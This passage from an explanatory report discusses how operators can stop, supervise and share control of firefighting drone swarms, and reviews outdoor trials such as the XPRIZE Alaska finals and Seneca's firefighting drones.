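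A stop command can even break the chain of drones relaying it. If the drones are flying away from the operator in single file, the nearest one stops first while the next continues for half a second, which widens the gap between them by 7.5 m. Drones already at the edge of radio range may lose contact in that time, and the drones beyond the gap would then keep flying.

The stop also has to spread by flooding (copying) rather than consensus (averaging). In one comparison from Sycara's talk, a leader's command took 20 steps to spread by flooding and 4,000 by consensus. At half a second per step, flooding would take 10 seconds and consensus about 33 minutes.

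#### Limits that need no message

With a time limit on each order, the drones stop unless the order is renewed. Each order expires after, say, 30 seconds, and the operator's system renews it every 10 seconds for as long as the operator wants the drones to continue. They need no stop signal, so this works even when they are behind a ridge or the operator's radio has failed. In the worst case, though, a drone flies for the full 30 seconds, which is 450 m at 15 m/s.

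A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops. Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of missing each renewal and stops when it misses three in a row. Twenty drones, each with 360 renewals an hour, would make about six needless stops an hour in total. Doubling the limit to 60 seconds would reduce this to about one every 150 hours, but a drone could then fly 900 m after the operator wanted it to stop.

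Geographic limits also work without a radio link. Each drone stores a boundary and does not fly past it. The boundary has to lie well inside the area that the drones must not leave, because a drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop, plus a margin for position error. The boundary also stays fixed when people and aircraft move. If the helicopter enters the permitted area, the drones keep searching around it, and a crew that moves after take-off may end up outside the area the boundary was meant to protect.

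A drone can return without an order when it loses contact, but the rule has to specify whether that means contact with the operator or with other drones. A swarm with short-range radios often works beyond the operator's reach, so if drones return whenever they lose the operator, they can't search places like the far side of a ridge. If each drone only has to hear a neighbour, ten drones cut off from the rest can stay in contact with each other and never trigger the return.

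Drones that return home when they lose contact can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose drone 10 in a chain of twenty fails, and drones 11 to 20 head home. As they come within range of drone 9, they regain contact, resume the search, fly out and lose contact again. To prevent this, a designer could require the operator's permission before a returning drone resumes work. If the operator's transmitter fails, all twenty may return to the same spot at once, and Hunt and Hauert's checklist includes this kind of gathering as a risk.

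### When stopping is the dangerous choice

In Walker and colleagues' experiment, the stop command switched off the robots' motors. That is reasonable for ground robots in an open area, but a drone whose rotors stop will fall, perhaps onto a firefighter. A stop command must instead make a drone with rotors hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so it would have to circle.

Hovering has its own dangers. A drone ordered to stop and hover may be above the fire, where it stays in heat and rising air that it would otherwise have left within seconds. Hovering also drains the battery. A drone 3 km from the vehicle needs 200 seconds to get home at 15 m/s, so with five minutes of power left it can hover for at most 100 seconds, assuming hovering uses power at the same rate as flying home. If it hovers any longer, it can't get back, and the service loses the drone and perhaps has another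 fire where it lands.

Stopping the drones would be the wrong override for the approaching helicopter. The pilot needs them to leave, because twenty hovering drones block the valley just as moving ones do. In a building, robots that stop while leading a firefighter through smoke leave that person without directions. The operator therefore needs separate commands for holding position, leaving by a safe route and landing. The fire service also has to decide in advance which of these a drone carries out when an order expires or contact is lost. The best default may be different over open moor than over a road full of campers.

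### A stop that only some drones hear

A stop command that reaches only some of the drones can be worse than none, because the drones that did not receive it still react to those that did. Under the averaging rule from the beginning of this section, a stopped drone acts as a stationary leader. If one drone stops and the other nineteen remain connected to it, all nineteen gather around it, possibly above the fire that prompted the order.

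If the first and last drones in the chain stop 1,900 m apart, the other eighteen come to rest only when each is midway between its neighbours. They end up spaced 100 m apart on the line between the two, which could look like a deliberate search line on the operator's display.

The result depends on the rule the drones follow. If they average their neighbours' speeds as well as their headings, a few stopped drones gradually slow the rest, and the stop may eventually succeed. If they average only headings, the moving drones leave the stopped ones behind. Whatever the rule, a stopped drone should tell its neighbours why it is not moving. They can then stop too, so that every drone still in contact carries out the order, or ignore the stopped drone when they calculate where to fly.

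Tests with real robots offer limited evidence about overrides. The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes a swarm of 40 real robots, programmed in a language called Proto, that was fairly robust to dropped messages and delays. Those robots were carrying out simple behaviours such as gathering and spreading out, and doing so reliably despite lost messages does not show that they would also stop reliably. Walker and colleagues gave their operators a stop command but did not test it separately, and their robots were simulated.

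A fire service could run its own test before using the swarm on the moor. It would send a stop command with three radios switched off and several drones behind the ridge, then repeat the test with the operator's transmitter off. The service should record how far the last drone to stop flew after the command, because an average could hide a few drones that flew much farther than the rest. It should also record where each drone ended up and whether the display showed which drones had not confirmed the command.

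## How much should be left to the swarm?

Leaving a decision to the drones saves the operator time and attention but removes a chance to catch an error. An operator who can reliably stop the drones can leave more decisions to them, because there is still time to correct some mistakes.

When a drone raises a heat alert on the moor, three others could join it at once or wait for the operator's approval. Suppose one alert in five comes from something harmless, such as a barn roof, and each false alert wastes 30 drone-minutes of searching (three drones for ten minutes). The operator takes two minutes to answer while the first drone circles, which uses 2 drone-minutes. An operator who catches 80% of the false alerts saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 drone-minutes per alert, more than the wait uses. A tired operator who catches only 20% saves 1.2, so asking for approval then uses more drone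 time than it saves. In both cases, the extra drones reach every real fire two minutes later.

### How many robots can one person look after?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can direct effectively at the same time. For robots that work independently, it depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

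fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot works well for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (240 + 30) / 30 = 9. After dealing with one robot, the operator has 4 minutes for the other eight before the first needs attention again.

This is optimistic even for independent robots, because it leaves no time for the operator to remember what each robot was doing. If that takes another 15 seconds, the interaction time is 45 seconds and the fan-out falls to 6.3. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If three need it at once, two have to wait.

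Kolling and colleagues treat fan-out as a special case of a broader question, which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. They distinguish three cases, using the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of programs:

- Constant effort, O(1): one command serves any number of robots. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an interface on which the user draws where a swarm of rovers should concentrate. Software sends the resulting target distribution to every rover, so the drawing takes as long for ten rovers as for a hundred.
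- Effort in proportion to the number of robots, O(*n*): each robot searches its own area and needs its own instructions. Twice as many robots need twice as many operators.
- Effort that grows faster than the number of robots, O(>*n*): the robots have to coordinate but cannot do so by themselves. If a person steers several robots that are pushing one box, each correction to one robot changes what the others have to do.

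The fan-out formula covers only the second case. It gives no limit for a swarm that responds to a single command, and it assumes that performance declines while the operator looks away. A swarm that is still settling after an order may do better if the operator leaves it alone.

Fan-out becomes useful again when the operator divides the swarm, but it then counts groups instead of robots. If each group on the moor can work alone for about four minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage nine groups of any size, provided that the groups do not affect each other. If the operator also has to spend five seconds checking each order against every other group, the limit drops to five. With five groups, each takes 50 seconds, so a group waits 200 seconds for its next turn. With six, it would wait 275 seconds, which is longer than it can work alone.

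### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest test of these ideas with real vehicles came from OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA on robot swarms in towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding small drones and ground robots at an army training site in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

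The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the vehicles. The vehicles searched for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives or information, and some tags could disable a vehicle. The commander launched the stages of a prepared mission plan and added orders, such as one to survey a particular building. The commander could pick the vehicles for a task or let a central program choose suitable ones nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own path, but the central assignment of tasks makes the system closer to a fleet than a swarm.

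A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while other sensors recorded speech and noise. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with overload starting at 60. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

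The title's figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, Commander 2 had 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in total. At most 91 of those were real, and they were not necessarily all active at once. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

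Overload did not simply rise with the number of vehicles, as a selection of the shifts shows.

| Shift | In command | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | Commander 1 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | Commander 1 | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Commander 2 | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Commander 2 | 81 real, up to 125 simulated | 6.1% |
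| 18 November, 13:30 | Both (only Commander 1 measured) | 140 real, later also 50 simulated | 0% |

Commander 1 was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. Speech data were missing for the simulated shift, so the software used a typical value, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

#### What overloaded the commanders

Both commanders complained about having to pick vehicles by hand. Commander 1 felt "red lined" whenever the automatic selection was untrustworthy. Once, the commander had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In Kolling and colleagues' terms, picking by hand turned a command that takes the same effort for any number of vehicles into one that takes more effort as the number grows.

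The mobile network was another cause, because the vehicles' reports at times arrived at least half a minute late. Commander 1 said afterwards, "We were flying blind." The longest period of overload came while Commander 2 was trying to issue orders during repeated system failures.

Vehicles also blocked each other's paths when many were launched at once. The commanders usually waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves. On 16 November, Commander 2 stepped in early to get the vehicles moving because important visitors were watching. During the visit, 16.2% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 4.7% afterwards. The extra orders and the stress of being watched probably each explain part of the difference. Both commanders also mentioned interruptions by colleagues, especially one who kept switching between asking for information and asking for new orders.

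#### How far the "Yes!" reaches

Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017, so a fire officer with a week's training might cope less well. The overload figures may be too low, because an eye tracker did not fit under the headset. Adams and colleagues instead estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, although they expected vision to add heavily to the workload in this job. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the software overestimate their physical workload. The study measured workload and did not compare how well missions went with different numbers of vehicles.

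The single commander also had plenty of help from people who changed batteries, watched for hazards and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also from the OFFSET programme, lists five roles in its human team: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. That team's commander set the objectives but did not directly command the swarm. A volunteer brigade that buys a hundred drones for one operator should therefore also plan who will charge them.

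Twenty drones on the moor are unlikely to be too many for the operator. The operator is more likely to struggle if the software cannot choose suitable drones by itself or if the drones' positions arrive late.

### When drones come and go

The number of drones in the air also changes during a fire, as some leave to recharge and others return. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. In the online study, 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

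People generally reported a higher workload when the swarm had just shrunk slightly than when its size had stayed the same. When it had just grown slightly, they reported the same workload or a lower one. For example, twelve drones tended to feel like more work after fourteen than after ten. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate after large increases and more accurate after large decreases.

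Hunt and colleagues explain the result for large changes as a mental reset. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences shrank instead. They still count the prediction as supported, which is hard to accept given its original wording. Small changes had only modest effects on workload, and the first study had only 16 participants and the second 18.

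Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones in small steps and using large changes to clear leftover workload. Small steps seem sensible for the moor, where recharged drones could rejoin the search two at a time. Large changes are riskier, because participants described sudden large increases as stressful. The experiment also didn't require anyone to give orders, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a missing drone automatically.

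### Letting the swarm weigh the operator's advice

*Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) proposes blending an operator's orders with the swarm's own decisions. The robots treat the operator's input as one more piece of information and combine it with what they sense, under their usual rules. This is meant to protect the swarm from the operator's mistakes. A swarm has no single point of failure, but giving one person full authority over it creates one, and that person may have a wrong map or be looking elsewhere.

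The simulated swarm imitates honeybees choosing a nest. A hundred robots leave a hub and explore at random. A robot that finds a possible site returns and advertises it to the others, and some of them go to check it. Robots advertise good sites for longer. When enough robots meet at one site, they start a process that moves the swarm there.

Crandall and colleagues ran this swarm without an operator 30 times in each of ten environments. In the easiest, 99.5% of the robots settled at the best site. In two others, only 8.8% and 3.3% did. About 70% chose a worse site in those two environments because an adequate one was near the hub, while the best was further away, near traps and obstacles. Traps also caught as many as 39.7% of the robots, depending on the environment. An operator who knew about the traps or the better site could have helped a great deal in the difficult environments, but hardly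 at all in the easiest one.

It is hard to decide how much influence the operator should have. In one example, the operator knows of a coming threat to the hub that the robots can't sense, and places an attracting beacon to draw them away. If the beacon is too weak, the robots may choose an excellent site that is still in danger. If it is too strong, they search only around the beacon and settle for a poor site beside it, even though there is a better one a little further away.

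Crandall and colleagues therefore limit the beacon. Each robot has some chance of ignoring it, it expires after a while, and the operator has to wait before placing another. A distracted operator cannot leave the swarm stuck around a forgotten beacon, and an operator's mistake will probably not mislead every robot.

We can still only guess how much influence an operator can have over a swarm before it loses its tolerance of faults. Crandall and colleagues sketched three possible curves. In the best case, the swarm stays robust under moderate influence. In the middle case, its robustness falls steadily as influence grows. In the worst case, it loses most of its robustness as soon as the operator has any influence. They did not test which curve is right, and no operators took part in the work.

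Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, later tested software that adjusted the operator's influence over a simulated honeybee swarm during the task. The results suggested that moderating influence matters when the operator's input may be either useful or destructive. The software seemed to work with simulated operators but failed with real people, so designers cannot rely on simulated operators to show that such software works.

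On the moor, shared control would suit advice about where to search, but an order to clear the airspace has to bind every drone. If each of the twenty drones has a 30% chance of ignoring a beacon and decides only once, about fourteen fly to the valley the operator marked and six keep searching elsewhere. If the operator chose the wrong valley, those six may still find the fire. But if the operator wants the drones out of the way of a helicopter, the same rule leaves about six of them in its path.

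### Changing the level of autonomy during a mission

A fire service could also vary the swarm's freedom over time. On a common ten-point scale, 1 means that a person controls everything and 10 means that the machine does. Kolling and colleagues place swarms at 7 or above, but describe two systems that let operators vary the level.

In one system, the robots either spread out by themselves or followed waypoints that the operator set for selected groups. Operators did best when they mixed the two. Another system let operators choose a separate level of autonomy for each part of a patrol and pursuit task. Operators improved the results somewhat, but the developers concluded that combining human and swarm autonomy needed much more work. Kolling and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and warn that switching between levels of autonomy could reduce situation awareness. The operator then has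 to keep track of how much the swarm is deciding as well as what it is doing.

If only the operator can change the swarm's level of autonomy, everyone knows who changed it, but the operator may be too busy to do so when it would help most. An event can trigger the change instead, such as a drone reaching the edge of the village or losing its radio link.

Software could also respond to physical signs that the operator is overloaded. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a review of 55 articles, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) describe physiological measurements as a possible trigger for reassigning tasks or bringing a person back into the loop. Adams and colleagues report an earlier laboratory experiment in which performance improved when software adjusted the autonomy to live estimates of workload. However, the participants supervised only one simulated aircraft, and the researchers knew the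 tasks in advance.

The OFFSET data show how such a trigger could misfire. At 10:43 on 16 November, the software put Commander 2's workload at 60.6, just inside the overload range. Part of the reason was a high estimate of physical workload, although the commander was not moving enough to justify it. The commander's own ratings gave an overall workload of only 39. Software that acted on the estimate would have taken decisions away from someone who did not feel overloaded. (People can misjudge their own workload as well, so the rating does not prove that the estimate was wrong.)

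If failing network links overload the operator, a command that gives the drones more freedom has to travel over the same links and may not arrive. The drones would have to switch to working more freely on their own when they lose contact, as Zhou and Hunt propose. Some might then be working freely while others wait for approval, and the operator could not tell which were which.

### Two operators, one swarm

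Adding a second operator seems an obvious way to reduce overload. On 18 November, the two OFFSET commanders directed the vehicles together for the first time. They divided the area into eastern and western halves and sat in the same room, where they could talk to each other. They deployed 110 of the 190 real and simulated vehicles available.

Commander 1's workload never reached overload in 1,046 estimates, and Commander 1 said that sharing had lowered it. Commander 2, whose workload nobody measured that day, said that sharing had raised theirs. There was more talk in the room, and Commander 2 had to announce any plans that might conflict with Commander 1's. When something happened near the boundary, it was hard to tell whose order had caused it. Neither commander could see the other's orders until they were sent, and the log did not record who had issued them.

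Commander 1's low workload estimates are weak evidence for sharing command, because Commander 2 was responsible for launching the mission plan and network failures left both commanders waiting for parts of the shift. Towards the end, both were giving orders in the eastern half and had to coordinate aloud, and Commander 1's estimated workload rose.

Dividing the ground between operators is harder with a true swarm, because drones near the boundary respond to neighbours on both sides of it. If one operator sends the western drones north and the other sends the eastern drones east, those near the boundary may average the two headings and fly north-east, which neither operator wanted.

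Operators can divide the work by task instead, as the GUARDIANS team did at its base station. On the moor, one person could give all the orders to the drones while a colleague checked the heat alerts. No drone would receive conflicting orders, but the first operator might become a bottleneck. If both need to give orders, the display should at least show each of them what the other is preparing and label every order with the sender's name.

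### Should a person approve every consequential act?

The case for requiring human approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. A drone that drops water on a crew may injure someone, whereas circling a barn roof unnecessarily wastes some battery. The operator may also know that the crew has just moved when the drone doesn't have that information. Many firefighters also want to keep making such decisions themselves.

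Steane and colleagues list three requirements for meaningful human control. People must be able to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough about the consequences, and be trained to control the swarm effectively. By this standard, an operator who approves a drop without looking at the video has no meaningful control, even though a human is in the loop.

One objection to requiring approval is the time it takes. If each of twenty drones asks for permission once every ten minutes, the operator receives 120 requests an hour. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes the entire hour. Checking each for five seconds would take only ten minutes, but five seconds is barely enough to open the video. With so many requests, operators are likely to start approving them without really checking. There seems to be no experiment on how swarm operators handle a long series of approvals, but people in Agrawal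 and Cleland-Huang's study often skipped the video when two reports arrived together.

Removing the requests altogether also carries a risk. Steane and colleagues warn that a person who only supervises for long periods may drift out of the loop, citing boredom, fatigue and complacency. The OFFSET commanders' workload never fell into the range that counts as underload, but their exercise was busy. Someone watching drones patrol a quiet moor throughout August would have much less to do, and might be slow to react when a fire started.

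Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly thinking of different actions. Ordinary search movements need no approval, because the drones can reverse them in seconds. Before three drones go to a heat source, the display could show the planned move and give the operator 20 seconds to veto it. The drones would go if nobody answered, so a busy operator would not delay them for long. Flights over the village and water drops near people should wait for explicit approval.

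An incident commander could also approve some acts in advance. On a part of the moor with no people, the commander might allow drops without requests for the next 30 minutes, so the drones could attack a small fire immediately. This one decision would cover any number of drones, but someone would have to cancel it before a crew entered the area. If the acts that still need approval produce six requests an hour, the operator can spend two minutes on each and still have 48 minutes for everything else.

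## How have firefighting swarms done outside the laboratory?

A commander who approves a water drop relies on drones to find the fire and reach it while it is still small. Since 2024, several teams have tested drones on this task outdoors with real flames. Most published results come from the drones' makers or their partners. The best evidence comes from a competition in Alaska in June 2026, where the organisers hid the fires and a journalist watched.

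### Four aircraft in Cornwall

In 2018, Lancashire's fire service spent 41 days fighting a moorland fire that covered 18 square kilometres near Bolton. To catch such fires earlier, it worked with Windracers, a British company that builds self-flying cargo aircraft, and researchers from the universities of Bristol and Sheffield. In 2024, the partners spent a week testing one large Windracers aircraft, called ULTRA, and three smaller drones at an airfield in Cornwall.

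According to the University of Bristol's *University researchers help develop AI-powered drones to prevent wildfires*, Sheffield's software searches thermal and ordinary images for fires. Bristol's software lets the aircraft coordinate to drop retardant, monitor the result and fly home, while fire crews supervise. Each ULTRA can carry 100 kg of retardant.

In the trial, the aircraft "successfully identified and approached" small, controlled fires, which fire crews monitored closely. The announcement doesn't give the number of fires, the detection times, or the number of misses or false alarms, and it doesn't claim that the aircraft put a fire out. According to a later profile in XPRIZE's *active teams*, a list of competition entrants, the team demonstrated "each subsystem", including aerial suppression. That wording suggests that the partners had shown searching, recognising fires and dropping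 suppressant separately, but not yet as one continuous mission.

Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service published almost the same text with the same quotations, so the two accounts count as one source. Everyone quoted took part in the project. The chief fire officer's support is still some evidence in the system's favour, because his crews would have to use it, but he spoke mostly about what it could do for firefighters in future.

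This system perhaps has the best claim to be a swarm of any that teams have flown at real fires. The chief described a drone that finds a fire and calls others to it, which resembles the rule that emptied the invented moor. A test with four aircraft is unlikely to reveal that problem, because at most three can answer a call. It is unclear from the announcement whether the aircraft coordinated directly or through a computer on the ground. Four aircraft at one airfield could not come close to testing the announcement's claim that a swarm could cover an area the size of Greece, about 130,000 square kilometres.

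### Ten minutes in Alaska

XPRIZE, a non-profit organisation that runs prize competitions, set a much harder test. Near the town of Nenana, each team's machines had ten minutes from ignition to find and put out a controlled burn hidden within 1,000 square kilometres. They had to do this without a pilot and leave alone decoys such as a barbecue or a campfire. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that each team had eight hours and up to three test fires, and that volunteers from the University of Alaska stood by to put out anything the machines missed.

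The decoy campfires were harder to rule out than a hot barn roof because they gave off smoke as well as heat. The machines have to tell a campfire from a wildfire by its size, its surroundings or whether people are sitting around it.

The distances were also demanding. A square of 1,000 square kilometres measures 31.6 km on each side, so a drone that starts in the middle is 22.4 km from the corners. It would have to average 134 km/h to reach a corner in ten minutes, even if the fire were detected instantly. A team could use several bases instead. If detection takes four minutes and no time is set aside for putting the fire out, a drone that flies at 50 km/h can cover 5 km in the remaining six minutes, which gives each base a circle of about 79 square kilometres. The team would need at least thirteen bases, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap.

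#### Most of the finalists never faced a fire

By January 2026, XPRIZE had tested thirteen teams at sites around the world and chosen five finalists. PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), a press release from the Californian power company that co-sponsored the contest, lists them as Anduril, Data Blanket, Dryad, FireSwarm Solutions and Wildfire Quest. They split $750,000 equally for demonstrating technical readiness.

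Three of the five teams did not fly a final test. FireSwarm Solutions, from Canada, withdrew after raising money from investors, and its co-founder told Mouallem it wanted to focus on getting the product to customers. Data Blanket also dropped out. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between high school students and professional drone companies, travelled to Alaska, but the US aviation regulator had not approved its suppressant capsule. The team switched to vacuum-sealed bags dropped through a trapdoor, then withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why.

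Data Blanket and FireSwarm were also the only two finalists that the January release described in terms of swarms. Without them, the final could show much less about swarms. AURA Foresight, which had not been on the January list, did compete, so the final had three teams.

#### Anduril's two missed fires

The American defence company Anduril entered a system that combined fixed sensor towers, drones and Lattice, a software platform that merges the sensor readings and assigns tasks. In its trial on 19 June, the system failed to detect either of the first two fires.

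With less than two hours left, the judges told Anduril it could withdraw, give up on detection and show only its suppression drones, or try a third fire. It chose the third fire. Mouallem describes the team struggling to reconcile its machines' detections. The swarm experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues asked about agreement between machines more than about anything else, and Anduril's trouble suggests that the question matters just as much for a centrally managed system. An operator would want to know when a tower reports smoke where a drone detects none.

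Two misses are too few to estimate how often the system fails. A system that finds half of all fires would miss two in a row a quarter of the time. It would also find three in a row one time in eight, so three successes would prove little. The three-fire format could show that a system was capable of the task, but not that a fire service could depend on it.

#### What Dryad showed

Dryad Networks, a German company, uses gas sensors that detect smoke and pass their alerts from sensor to sensor by radio. It installed 170 of them for Alaska. After an alert, an observation drone takes off to confirm and pinpoint the fire, and a second drone then drops up to 100 litres of suppressant.

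Dryad Networks reports in *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) that its sensors detected and verified the target fire in "12 minutes or less", that the system ignored the decoys, and that the suppression drone hit the fire. The company does not claim that the fire went out, and detection and verification alone may have taken longer than the ten minutes that the rules allowed for the whole task.

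Gas sensors might need that long because of the distance smoke has to travel to reach them. If Dryad had spread its 170 sensors evenly over the whole zone, they would have been about 2.4 km apart, and a fire could have started up to 1.7 km from the nearest one. Smoke drifting straight towards a sensor at 3 m/s would take about nine and a half minutes to cover 1.7 km. Dryad may have placed the sensors better than that, but a fire service that wants faster alerts from such a network would probably have to buy many more.

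XPRIZE's judges backed up part of Dryad's account by recognising it for "end-to-end autonomy", meaning its machines went from alert to response by themselves. The detection time and the hit on the fire are Dryad's own claims.

#### Is AURA Foresight the team from Cornwall?

Mostly, yes. The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* describes AURA Foresight as the British AURA team, which Bristol leads, together with Fire Foresight, an Australian company that builds networks for detecting bushfires. The University of Sheffield confirms that its researchers competed as part of the team, and Lancashire's fire service is a partner as well. Tzoumas, the researcher behind *ULTRA-SWARM*, is one of the team's leaders. (Bristol gives the search area as 700 square kilometres, whereas XPRIZE and the team itself give 1,000.)

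AURA and Fire Foresight had reached the semi-finals as separate teams. The University of Sheffield's *Tackling wildfires with AI and swarms of UAVs* describes AURA's semi-final in Lancashire. Sheffield's software marked fire and smoke in the pictures from four drones, and Bristol supplied a digital twin, a computer model of the drones, for controlling them.

The aircraft had changed since Cornwall, though. Windracers entered the competition with a plan for a group of ULTRAs that would search together and drop retardant on the fires they found (Windracers, 2024). Neither university lists the company among the partners for Alaska. *Transforming wildfire response with autonomous drone swarms*, by the drone supplier Heliguy, reports that Heliguy rented the team several models made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI, and cameras for them. The Alaska result therefore does not show how well the large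 aircraft from Cornwall works.

AURA Foresight's method had also moved away from drones that patrol and find fires themselves. In Robohub's *AURA Foresight Reaches Global XPRIZE Wildfire Finals in Alaska* (2026), the team explains that fixed heat sensors and cameras monitor the land, software picks out possible fires, and drones then check them. XPRIZE credited the team with autonomous detection within ten minutes. This result is independent, but it covers only detection, and the ten-minute limit also includes putting the fire out.

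### Two figures for one award

Nobody won the top prize of $3.5 million, but XPRIZE (2026) announced smaller awards in September. Anduril received $1.2 million for first place, Dryad $800,000 for second and AURA Foresight $500,000 for third. Anduril also received a $1 million bonus for accurate detection, funded by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

Reports that give only $1.2 million leave out the bonus. For example, T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams to Advance Wildfire Detection* puts the total for the three teams at $2.5 million instead of $3.5 million. Its headline figure of $3.5 million includes roughly $1 million for a separate contest in detecting fires from space. So $3.5 million can refer to the prize that nobody won, the three teams' awards with the bonus, or the awards in both contests without it.

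Anduril's system won the bonus despite missing its first two fires. Under the rules, the bonus went to the eligible team with the most accurate, precise and rapid detection, so the judges were comparing teams rather than certifying that any system was reliable. Anduril's third attempt may also have gone much better. XPRIZE praised its "rapid and precise" detection but published no times, distances, error counts or results for individual fires with the announcement.

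Anduril's first place is hard to interpret for the same reason. XPRIZE recognised the company for an "integrated detection-to-suppression" path through its software, which describes how the parts fit together but not how well the system suppressed a fire. A fire service choosing between the three systems would need the results of each attempt, including the failures.

XPRIZE plans to spend the next 12 to 15 months helping teams from both contests bring their technology into use, including through field trials. PG&E has promised more than $1 million in money and other support. Dryad expects to run its own trials with customers in 2027 and to sell its firefighting drones from 2028. It already sells the sensors that alert people to fires, and reports recent deliveries of 10,000 to France and more than 7,000 to Italy.

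### Seneca's five drones

The Californian company Seneca gives its drones a narrower job. They do not have to search 1,000 square kilometres, because someone else finds the fire. TechSpot describes how a mission works:

1. A camera, a lookout sensor or an emergency caller reports a fire.
2. Firefighters enter its position in an app as a waypoint, a place for the drones to fly to. They can also mark areas that the drones must avoid.
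3. Five drones take off from a platform that a vehicle has towed into place. Firefighters do not steer them directly.
4. The drones attack the fire one after another and return to the platform, where a technician refills them and changes their batteries.
5. Once a crew reaches the fire, it decides whether the drones should make further runs.

The drones fly and aim themselves. Over the fire, onboard software estimates the distance and the wind, then chooses the angle and speed at which to release the water or retardant. Because firefighters choose the target, the group is a fleet, although KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*, a radio report from November 2026, calls it a swarm.

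#### How much can they carry?

TechSpot reports that each drone carries about 100 pounds (45 kg), so five drones would carry about 60 US gallons (230 litres) of water. Seneca advertises more than 500 gallons of "finished foam". Both figures can be right if the liquid expands about eightfold, since finished foam is mostly air. Foam clings to fuel and can smother a small fire, but KJZZ's comparison with a small fire engine holds only for the volume of foam.

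Joe Stutler, a firefighter for nearly 60 years and an incident commander for decades, told KJZZ that he had rarely seen a drop of 3,000 gallons of water put anything out. He was talking about aircraft on larger fires, which Seneca does not propose to replace. But the drones' load is one-fiftieth that size and can only work on a fire that has hardly begun, so their value depends on early reports and short flights.

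Seneca claims its drones can respond to a fire within five to ten minutes. At their average speed of about 30 miles an hour, they cover 5 miles in ten minutes, so the claim is plausible for fires up to 5 miles from the platform. The company's founder gives their range as 5 to 10 miles, and at that speed a 10-mile flight would take twenty minutes.

#### What two fire services are buying

The fire service in Aspen, Colorado, told KJZZ that it would pay about $2.5 million over five years, or $500,000 a year, with money from private donors. If the drones attacked 50 fires a year, that would be $10,000 per fire, not counting staff and training. Seneca's founder claims a cost "two orders of magnitude" below that of helicopters, but the comparison depends heavily on how often a service flies its drones and how many fires they put out.

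Aspen's deputy chief wants to send the drones to remote lightning strikes while they are still smouldering, before crews can get there. In late October 2026 the service got permission to fly, on condition that someone keeps every drone in sight. A fire behind a ridge would then need an observer on or beyond the ridge, which removes some of the advantage of sending drones to remote fires. Flights could begin in 2027, once the crews have finished training.

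San Bernardino County in California has also ordered five drones, for delivery in the first half of 2027. AVweb reports that one pilot is to supervise several of them. The county watched the company's Argo-1 drone locate and suppress a fire at a demonstration in December 2025. Its fire chief, Dan Munsey, aims to stop 90% of fires before they grow larger than 10 square feet, just under one square metre.

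Whether the county can reach this goal will depend mostly on what is burning and how soon somebody reports it. A circular fire of that size has a radius of 54 cm, so a fire whose edge advances by just 10 cm a minute would pass the limit in less than five and a half minutes, when drones with a response time of five to ten minutes may still be on their way. A smouldering tree might stay within the limit for hours, much longer than a fire in dry grass. AVweb notes that the county has released no operational results that show whether the drones can meet the goal.

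#### Prescribed burns are an easy test

By November 2026, crews had used Seneca's drones only on prescribed burns in California, with the company's staff helping. Crews light these fires on purpose to clear vegetation, so they know where the fire is, wait for suitable weather, and stand ready to control it. They can use such burns to test whether a drone aims well and whether foam puts out the flames, but not whether the drones would have reached an unexpected fire in time.

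Stutler likes the idea of drones that can work at night, when crewed aircraft often don't fly, and that spare pilots some of the risk. He would try them if he could. But he had not seen any results, and he expects to need firefighters on the ground however well the drones perform. He has no connection to Aspen's fire service or to Seneca, so he is the most independent commentator on the system so far.

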